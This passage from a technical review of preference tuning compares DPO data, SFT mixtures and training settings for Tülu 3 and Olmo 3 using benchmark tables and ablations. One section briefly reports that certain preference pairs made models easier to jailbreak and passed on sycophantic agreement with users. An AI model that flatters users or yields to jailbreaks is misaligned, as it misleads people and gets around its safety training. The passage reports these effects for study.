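| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its score on every benchmark, while training it to prefer those responses to Qwen3 0.6B's raised its average by 2.6 points. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation lowered the scores because Qwen3 32B's responses were worse than the model's SFT data, much of which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

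This case differs from the one in the hypothesis. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, scored 13 points higher than Olmo 3 on average, and Olmo 3 stayed well below it after DPO. The experiment shows that DPO can improve a model using text that no longer helps in SFT, but it doesn't show that a model can outperform the model that wrote its chosen responses.

A wide gap between two models in a skill also didn't guarantee that training on their pairs would improve that skill. The two Qwen models were 25 points apart on IFEval, yet Olmo 3's IFEval score fell by 4.5 points. Perhaps few pairs had one response that followed a precise instruction and one that didn't, or Olmo 3 learned other differences more readily.

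The gain lasted through RLVR, the next stage of training. On a similar set of benchmarks, with one run per recipe, the 7B model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three. Pairs from two outside models added 2.6 points, slightly more than the 1.8 from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, and they still added 2.2 points when RLVR followed. The DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make the model give its usual best answer more consistently.

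SmolLM3, a small open model that Hugging Face released in 2025, used a similar set-up. Ettinger and colleagues cite it as a precedent for pairing models of different reasoning ability, and note that, unlike SmolLM3, most recent thinking models had no preference tuning. SmolLM3's developers did not use reinforcement learning after DPO.

### Olmo 3's instruct model

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues compared preference pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge. The table gives average benchmark scores for a 7B development model.

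| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with a wider gap | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Wider-gap judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs | 60.4 |

The OLMo 2 pairs came from much the same pipeline as Tülu 3's. The team tried to improve on them by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using more recent models to write the responses, but the average score didn't rise. They suspect that the newer models all wrote such good responses that the chosen and rejected ones differed little in quality.

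They then made the rejected responses worse by including responses from weaker models for every prompt and always using the worst response as the rejected one, which raised the average by 2.0 points. Neither change should have much effect on which response the judge ranked highest, so the gain is good evidence that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses itself matters. The Qwen3 pairs, which needed no judge, did about as well.

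Combining both kinds of pair added another 2.8 points. Ettinger and colleagues found that the two kinds improved different benchmarks, so their benefits added up. The combined data also included responses from more models, which would make any one model's style a less reliable clue to the label.

Olmo 3 wrote none of the text in the OLMo 2 pairs, which predate it, or in the Qwen3 row, where the two Qwen3 models wrote every pair. The team describes most of the writers of the newer judged pairs as very capable models, which leaves open whether Olmo 3's own SFT checkpoint was among the writers. The 2.0 points gained from widening the gap therefore aren't evidence for or against using the model's own responses.

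### Unwanted lessons from two writers

Besides style, a model trained on pairs from two other models can learn an unwanted difference in their safety. The best Qwen pairs in the Tülu 3 test lowered the average score on six safety benchmarks from 93.2 to 85.5, while the official data lowered it to 87.3. The larger loss came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so on this measure the preferred responses came from the worse model.

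Sycophancy can spread the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a tendency to agree with the user came from pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two models that wrote Olmo 3's pairs, even though the data was neutral.

Model size can also be a poor guide to which answer is better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the answers in seven sets of pairs, each written by a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Exactly one answer was correct in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs, and in most of the others both were wrong. On reasoning tasks, the larger models were correct 6.3 to 7.7 percentage points more often. These figures imply that the smaller model wrote the correct answer in about a third of the pairs that had only one. Separately, training Qwen3-8B on pairs from the 7B and 3B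 versions of the search agent ZeroSearch lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

### When one pair of models is not enough

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues reported that training on response pairs from two models usually gave much worse results than training on judged pairs from many models. They kept the prompts from the preference data for the 1B OLMo 2 model and replaced the responses with those from one of five model pairs: Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B and 1B, OLMo 2 7B and 1B, or Gemma 2 27B and 9B. Each run made 1,000 updates with a batch size of 128. The table shows the change in the average score over seven benchmarks, none graded by a judge model.

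| Model in training | Judged pairs | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | Mean of the five pairs | Best of the five | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.17 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.32 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.14 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

Pairs from two models still raised the average in 17 of these 20 runs, but usually by less than a point. Mistral was the exception, as two of the five model pairings slightly beat the judged data. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B lowered the average for a fifth model, Qwen1.5 7B, by 3.0 points. The 1B OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint, for which Ai2 had designed the prompts, gained 4.8 points from the judged pairs on four benchmarks and lost 0.1 on average from the two-model pairs.

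Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results to style. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias and still did badly, so length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K questions using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and bullet points. On their measure, 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The classifier reached 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair that they picked as an extreme case.

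They also found that models ranked many more of their training pairs correctly when only two models had written all the responses, but didn't score higher on benchmarks. They interpret this as models learning to recognise which model wrote each response. But a 32B model's responses may be easy to tell from a 0.6B model's because they are much better, so high training accuracy doesn't prove that a model relied on style.

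A more direct test used responses from nine models, still without a judge. The researchers sorted the nine into three tiers by their scores on GSM8K, IFEval and a coding benchmark, and always treated the response from the higher tier as the preferred one. For three of the four trained models in the table, this worked better than the average of the five pairs of models. For Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral, though, the best single pair worked better than using all nine. Using more models seems to reduce the risk of choosing a poor pair, but the judged data still gave clearly better results for every trained model except Mistral.

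These results are hard to reconcile with the gains in Olmo 3. Preference pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B added 5.7 points to the Olmo 3 Instruct development model but at most 0.32 to the models in the table. The two studies used different prompts and benchmarks, and Olmo 3 started out much stronger. Curci and colleagues also didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, the model pair that matched Tülu 3. That pair's chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its success.

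The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two models needed lower rates than the judged pairs, and extended their search down to 1 × 10⁻⁸. But their initial runs with Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and some of the later ones, included no rate below 1 × 10⁻⁷. Geng and colleagues had tried rates as low as 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the final Olmo 3 Think models were also trained at rates below 1 × 10⁻⁷. Some of the worst results might have been better with a lower learning rate.

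### The missing comparison with the model's own responses

The gains in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 contradict the claim that a model can improve only by seeing its own mistakes. Qwen3 0.6B makes errors that a 7B reasoning model would seldom make. By Tajwar and colleagues' argument, making those exact responses less likely should free very little probability for better ones. The most likely explanation is that the 7B model generalises from them to similar mistakes of its own, much as DPO generalised across shared features in Song and colleagues' experiment.

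These results don't rule out a benefit from adding a model's own responses. The official Tülu 3 dataset contains too little text by the SFT model to represent on-policy data. Curci and colleagues don't say whether their judged pairs included responses from the models they trained.

The early experiments by Geng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, though they were not designed as one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 64.5 after training on the filtered UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written, and 64.3 after training to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model. The benchmarks were the same, but the prompts differed, and the quality gaps between paired responses probably did too. Both results are within 0.6 points of the starting score.

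The missing test could build on the 21 Qwen datasets. An experimenter could have the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint write one or both responses to the same prompts, then compare the resulting datasets with Qwen datasets that have an equal gap and equally good chosen responses. The comparison would work best above a gap of 0.55, where scores have levelled off, so a small mismatch between the gaps would hardly matter.

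## How the gains compare with changes to the supervised data

Time and money spent on preference pairs could go into the SFT mixture instead. In Tülu 3, a better SFT mixture raised the average score far more than a better preference dataset did. DPO was still worth running because it improved different benchmarks and needed much less training.

### What each stage added

The table gives average scores after each stage of the two recipes. The Olmo 3 averages are plain means of the published benchmark scores. Each recipe used its own benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

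| Model | Benchmarks | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 12 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 10 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 17 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 20 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 20 | 52.1 | 61.4 | 66.2 |

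DPO added about two to four points to the Tülu 3 and Think models, and seven to nine to the Instruct models. The effect varied by benchmark. After DPO, the 405B Tülu 3 model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9, while its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.4 to 49.8.

The next table shows some of the Instruct results from Ettinger and colleagues. BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short programming problems.

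| Benchmark | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| BigBench-Hard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 82.1 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 47.9 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.8 | 72.9 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| MBPP+ | 56.5 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
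| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

The 7B model lost about a point on two of the three coding tests, but the 32B model improved on all three. Mathematics and reasoning scores improved most at both sizes, possibly because the models had learned to answer briefly from SFT data with the reasoning traces removed, and DPO then lengthened their answers.

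In Ettinger and colleagues' tests on the 7B Think model, DPO's gains mostly added to those from reinforcement learning (RLVR). Together the two stages added 4.0 points, close to the 4.4 expected if their gains were independent. DPO helped more on LiveCodeBench, raising it from 67.8 to 75.1, compared with 70.7 for RLVR. On IFEval, RLVR raised the score from 77.9 to 82.8, while DPO lowered it to 75.9.

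DPO can add much less when the model has already learned the task through SFT. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes agents that use an automated solver to answer logic problems. The 4-billion-parameter agent solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO. After DPO, it solved 25 problems it had not solved before and failed to solve eight that it had. DPO improved reliability more consistently. At 27 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in all four attempts rose by 1.2 percentage points.

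### Removing and replacing supervised data in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues removed one part of the 8B model's SFT mixture at a time and retrained the model. The shares below are approximate and come from the published prompt counts. The full mixture averages 60.1 here instead of 60.6 because the ablation table has lower scores for two of the twelve benchmarks.

| Data removed | Share of the mixture | Average | Largest loss |
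|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.1 | – |
| WildChat conversations | 11% | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2, from 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona prompts | 30% | 58.6 | IFEval, from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics | 36% | 58.2 | GSM8K, from 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 12% | 58.0 | Safety, from 93.1 to 74.7 |

Each removal lowered the score by 1.2 to 2.1 points, and scores across the five random seeds that Lambert and colleagues tried for the 8B model differed by only 0.3. The whole DPO stage added 4.1 points. That gain is measured against a model with no preference tuning, while each ablation removes only part of an SFT mixture, so the figures don't show that preference data is two or three times as valuable as supervised data. The equivalent test for SFT would be to skip the stage.

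An ablation also understates a dataset's effect if the rest of the mixture has the same effect. About 220,000 of the roughly 334,000 mathematics prompts were persona prompts. When Lambert and colleagues removed all the persona data, the MATH score fell only from 31.5 to 30.1, and the GSM8K score rose slightly, although the paper reports a drop. When they removed the mathematics data, the MATH score fell to 23.5. The other 114,000 mathematics prompts were evidently enough to produce most of the benefit.

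It is fairer to compare the gains from replacing an older dataset with the final one at each stage. Replacing the SFT mixture of Tülu 2, the previous version of the recipe, with the Tülu 3 mixture raised the average after SFT from 48.3 to 60.1 at 8B and from 63.6 to 72.6 at 70B. Replacing UltraFeedback with the final preference mix raised the average after DPO by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. The gain from changing the supervised data was more than six times as large at 8B and nearly three times as large at 70B.

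Those ratios depend on how good the older datasets were. UltraFeedback was arguably still the best open preference dataset in 2024, so it was hard to beat, whereas models trained on the Tülu 2 mixture had obvious weaknesses in instruction-following and safety. The supervised gain was also measured before DPO, which might have fixed some of those weaknesses.

SFT and DPO improved different skills. The table compares the effect of changing the SFT mixture with that of the whole DPO stage for the 8B model.

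| Benchmark | Change from the new SFT mixture | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +30.5 | +8.3 |
| Safety | +22.4 | −5.9 |
| HumanEval | +19.3 | −2.3 |
| MATH | +17.5 | +10.5 |
| GSM8K | +15.8 | +8.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +3.5 | +21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.6 | +9.3 |
| Average of 12 | +11.8 | +4.1 |

On these scores, the preference stage did not improve code or safety, and the new SFT mixture improved open-ended conversation only slightly.

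Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the SFT mixture, keeping its proportions the same. The average score rose with the amount of data, up to the full mixture of 939,344 prompts. GSM8K scores improved a lot, while TruthfulQA scores fell. These runs have the same weakness as the experiments on preference dataset size, because larger samples also meant more updates. The team stopped at this size because it had set aside the remaining prompts for preference tuning, so the results don't show when adding supervised data stops helping.

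### Adding supervised data in Olmo 3

To test categories of SFT data for the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 examples from one category to a starting set of 100,000 and trained an OLMo 2 model on the result. Training on the starting examples alone gave an average of 29.0 on eight benchmarks. Adding WildChat conversations raised the average to 30.9, and adding instruction-following data raised it to 30.7. Adding safety data lowered it to 27.0, though none of the eight benchmarks measures safety.

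Although the average changed little, scores for individual skills changed a lot. Instruction-following data raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1, mathematics data raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2, and WildChat raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2. Code data raised HumanEval+ from 23.2 to 26.8, whereas extra code prompts in the preference data had lowered coding scores. Supervised examples seem more dependable for teaching a particular skill, but they can also weaken other skills. The instruction-following data lowered HumanEval+ to 14.6, and the mathematics data lowered IFEval to 54.0.

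Similar tests for the Think models produced larger differences. The starting mixture, 100,000 examples from a single reasoning dataset, averaged 39.2 on nine benchmarks. Adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of verified reasoning examples, raised the average by 8.1 points, to 47.3. Because the starting mixture was so narrow, any new source would probably have helped more. In both sets of tests, adding a dataset could double the number of examples and therefore the length of training, so the gains aren't due to the new subject matter alone.

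Ettinger and colleagues' biggest supervised change for Olmo 3 Instruct was to start its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. On an intermediate 7B version, this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Nine of those benchmarks also appear in the final 7B results, and on these nine the new starting point added 3.3 points while DPO added 8.0.

The two changes helped on different benchmarks. Starting from the Think checkpoint added three to five points on each of the three coding tests, where DPO made little difference to the 7B model. It added only 0.1 points on BigBench-Hard and AlpacaEval, where DPO added 18 and 21. Starting from that checkpoint was also a large change, because it had been trained on almost 2.3 million examples. Ai2 had already paid for that training, but a developer who wanted only an Instruct model would have to pay for it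 too.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) directly tested whether the next thousand examples should be SFT examples or preference pairs, which none of these ablations shows. Its more than 1,000 training runs used between 100 and 20,000 examples in total, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% going to SFT and the rest to DPO. Separate runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and grade-school mathematics, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B base models.

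With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, the best results usually came from using a larger share as preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Dropping SFT worked badly, especially for mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for step-by-step working. DPO on 10,000 pairs encouraged some working but didn't teach the required format or improve accuracy much. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT before DPO fixed the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that a little SFT helps because DPO penalises large departures from the reference model's style, and SFT gives it a reference that already writes in the right style.

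The study supports using a large share of a small data budget for preference data when training a single skill. It gives less guidance on training a general assistant with a million SFT examples, where each task may already have enough examples to teach its format. The researchers trained small adapters instead of all the weights. They also counted an SFT example and a preference pair as equal, although a pair contains two responses and so gives the model more text to learn from.

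The relative cost of SFT and preference data depends on how developers make them. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce mathematics data in early 2025, an SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference pair $0.0011. The judging pipeline behind Tülu 3 was far more expensive. Geng and colleagues avoided its GPT-4o fees, which work out to nearly $0.04 per pair.

DPO needs less computation than the other two stages. The table shows GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran), calculated from the published run times.

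| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 192 | 80 | 520 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 3,200 | 1,216 | 2,880 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 9,216 | At most 1,152 | About 27,000 |

For the 8B Tülu 3 model, DPO added 4.1 points using 80 GPU-hours, and RLVR then added 0.4 points using 520. The GPU-hours for SFT and DPO exclude generating and judging the responses, while those for reinforcement learning include generation, so the comparison somewhat favors DPO. The GPU-hours also cover only single runs, although developers repeat each stage many times to find good settings.

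### Lambert's forecast

In a 2024 blog post announcing Tülu 3, Lambert wrote that its preference data had grown to more than 300,000 prompts, about 30% of the size of the SFT set. The ratio was 29% for the 8B model and 36% for the 70B model. Lambert predicted that future preference sets would have about as many prompts as SFT sets.

Ai2's next recipe lowered the ratio of preference data to SFT data. Olmo 3 Instruct used 259,922 prompts for DPO and 2,152,112 for SFT, a ratio of 12%. For the Think models, the ratio was 7% at 7B and 9% at 32B. The Instruct SFT set was more than twice the size of Tülu 3's, while the preference set was about the same size.

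Counting distinct prompts would narrow the difference, because the SFT totals include repeats. The Think mixture has 752,997 examples from one mathematics source that repeats each problem 16 times with different solutions, so they cover about 47,000 distinct problems.

The reversal happened partly because more pairs had stopped helping on some of Olmo 3's benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also took a larger share of the prompts, with the number rising from about 30,000 in Tülu 3 to 171,950 in Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2's choice doesn't prove that 12% is the best ratio, because neither the Tülu 3 recipe nor the Olmo 3 recipe varied the ratio while keeping the total fixed. Experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues favoured three preference pairs for every SFT example.

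### When the weaker SFT model is the better starting point

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 ablations rank SFT mixtures by their scores before DPO, and the ranking may change afterwards. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on bringing academic research into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe two SFT models, the weaker of which became much stronger than the other after DPO. They give no scores for either model. They offer an organisational explanation, that researchers study preference tuning by itself, while in a large project every stage of the pipeline is changing at once.

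Suppose one mixture scores 60 after SFT and 66 after DPO, while another scores 61 and 64. A team that chooses its mixture by the SFT score will pick the second and finish two points lower. This could happen when SFT data and preference data teach the same thing. In Tülu 3, including WildChat conversations in the SFT data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score after SFT by 4.9 points, but DPO alone added 21, so a model trained without WildChat in SFT might largely catch up. The gap could also widen if the conversations prepare the model to learn more from the preference pairs.

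The closest published example of a reversal is *StatLLaMA* (2026), which specialised a Llama model in statistics. *StatLLaMA* applied DPO to three SFT models, one with balanced abilities and two that were better at statistics but had lost some general ability. After DPO, one of the specialised models was the best and most balanced across three benchmarks. This shows that DPO can repair a weakness left by SFT, but it isn't a clean reversal because that model was already ahead on statistics before DPO.

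The amount of SFT can also change which preference method looks best. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that detect security flaws in code, starting DPO after five passes of SFT instead of one raised its single-attempt score by 34.9% in relative terms. The same change raised the score of ORPO, which combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss, by only 14.5%. ORPO scored higher than DPO after one pass of SFT but fell behind with more.

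In Feng and Yang's experiments with GPT-2, the SFT checkpoint that scored higher before DPO also scored higher after it. Accuracy at recognising equivalent questions was 89.24% after three passes of SFT and 89.87% after nine. DPO raised these figures to 89.77% and 90.05%, a larger gain for the weaker checkpoint. The preference pairs contained the same correct labels as the SFT data, so they added little new information. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences are all less than one percentage point.

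Ettinger and colleagues found that limiting the length difference within preference pairs lowered Olmo 3 Instruct's scores after DPO but improved its performance after reinforcement learning. They suspect this happened at 7B because training capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a model that wrote concisely could do more within the cap. For the final Instruct models, they ran reinforcement learning on two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower score whose answers they preferred when they read them, and chose between the results afterward.

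## How the gains compare with changes to the DPO loss and settings

While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran preference tuning eleven times from one early SFT checkpoint, on the same UltraFeedback pairs, changing only the algorithm and its settings. Average scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. By comparison, replacing UltraFeedback with the much larger final mix for the 8B model added 1.8 points. Poorly chosen settings could easily hide the benefit of a larger dataset, or make a dataset with no benefit appear to help.

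### Eleven runs on the same pairs

| Algorithm | Learning rate | β | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Standard DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
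| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only two of the eleven runs beat the SFT checkpoint. Both used length-normalised DPO, so Lambert and colleagues adopted it. But these runs are weak evidence that it is the better loss. Six runs used it, against one or two for each alternative, and one of those six had the lowest score. Standard DPO was run only once, with three passes over the data. At the same learning rate and number of passes, length-normalised DPO scored from well below standard DPO to half a point above it, depending on β. Standard DPO might also have done better with a single pass.

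Gentler training had a clearer benefit. Compared with the run that scored 53.4, raising β from 5 to 15 added 2.3 points, cutting the learning rate to a fifth added 2.7, and making one pass over the data instead of three added 3.9. The highest β only brought the model back to its SFT score, so it may have mostly limited the damage from training too long.

Lambert and colleagues later compared PPO with DPO again, using a newer preference mix and trying several settings for PPO. PPO's average was slightly below DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing time. They trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, so PPO might have improved with more work. Ivison and colleagues had found PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average, but tuning could easily reverse a gap that small.

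Changing the judge had much less effect. In the test of five judges on the same UltraFeedback responses, the averages were 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. That 0.7-point range is less than a tenth of the range across settings. All five judges were capable models, though, and Guo and colleagues found that much smaller labellers could erase the benefit of online DPO.

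### A learning rate that decides which dataset is better

Lambert and colleagues tested two preference mixes at 70B, and which mix did better depended on the learning rate. They also tried two lower rates on Mix 1, which combined instruction-following pairs from persona prompts, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, and on-policy pairs for prompts from the SFT mixture. Mix 2 is the final 70B dataset.

| Learning rate | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Advantage of Mix 2 |
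|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 | −1.60 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 | +3.18 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.12 | – | – |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.06 | – | – |

A test at a single rate could have favoured either mix. The fairest comparison uses each mix's best rate, and Mix 2 then leads by 1.61 points. That lead is uncertain because Mix 1 did best at the highest rate tried and Mix 2 at the lower of its two, so either might improve further outside the tested range. The table also gives only one score per setting, with no estimate of the noise.

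The mixes may have needed different learning rates because they differ in size. Mix 2 has 334,302 pairs. Lambert and colleagues don't give the size of Mix 1, but the usual sizes of its sources suggest about 100,000. With one pass and equal batch sizes, training on Mix 2 would take more than three times as many updates. The number of pairs times the peak learning rate is a crude measure of total training. It was about 0.05 at the best rate for Mix 1 and about 0.07 at the best rate for Mix 2. At the higher rate, it was about 0.17 for Mix 2, which may have been too much. If this explanation is right, a larger dataset would need a lower rate, but two datasets can't establish a rule.

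### Alternatives to the DPO loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of variations on the DPO loss, but their advantages tend to shrink when every method is tuned properly. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), every method did about as well as DPO or worse after tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared standard DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO over a grid of settings. At their best settings, the three scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO did better across the rest of the grid, so they are safer for a developer who can do only a few runs. However, both SimPO runs in Tülu 3 ended below the SFT checkpoint.

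*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares standard DPO with 19 other versions of the loss on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with five runs each. None scored significantly higher than standard DPO on GSM8K, but the test could detect only large differences. Repeated DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the significance threshold was strict to account for the 19 comparisons, so even ORPO's 4.1-point advantage was not significant.

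SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. The likely cause is its β of 0.1, compared with 2 and 10 in the Tülu 3 runs. SimPO trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, with a target gap of γ/β, where γ is another setting. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the target is 5, which would make a typical token in the chosen response about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected response. Raising β to 2 would lower the target to 0.25, or about 1.3 times as likely. Yet at 7 billion parameters, with the same β and γ as in the low-scoring run, SimPO scored 85.8 and beat DPO by two points. The 7-billion run trained small adapters instead of all the weights, but the paper reports almost no difference between the two kinds of training at 3 billion parameters.

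The choice of method mattered mainly on the task used for training. Models trained on GSM8K problems with five different methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH.

### A sweep across five model sizes

The Qwen3 experiments that Mahadik and colleagues published in October 2026 covered far more settings. The models had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the main runs used standard DPO on 258,622 of Olmo 3's Instruct pairs. The researchers trained each model with at least nine settings, combining three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) with three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and trained the 4B model with 18. They tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks graded by a judge model and seven benchmarks that need no judge.

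One of the chat benchmarks gives an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which the difference d between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At 4B, the best setting was about 295 points above the worst, a win rate of 84.5%. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. The worst setting was therefore roughly 120 points below the SFT checkpoint, which had no preference tuning.

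No single setting was best on every benchmark. At 4B, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked best on the chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best on the others. At 8B, the best rates for the two groups differed by a factor of ten. The ranking of settings was fairly consistent across the four chat benchmarks but often differed across the other seven, as one would expect from tests of different skills.

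Developers can't avoid this by choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting tested and 1 for the worst. Choosing by held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across all benchmarks, and the rank correlation between held-out loss and benchmark results was only 0.14. This is partly because β enters the loss directly, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But comparing learning rates at a fixed β didn't solve the problem, since the correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

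The UltraFeedback runs used 60,000 pairs and the nine shared settings. The table shows the best learning rate and β for each dataset, judged by all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using one dataset's setting on the other.

| Model | Best on Olmo 3 pairs | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of Olmo 3 setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback setting on Olmo 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
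| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings for each dataset was the worst for the other. Comparing the datasets with settings tuned on only one would therefore have seriously underrated the other.

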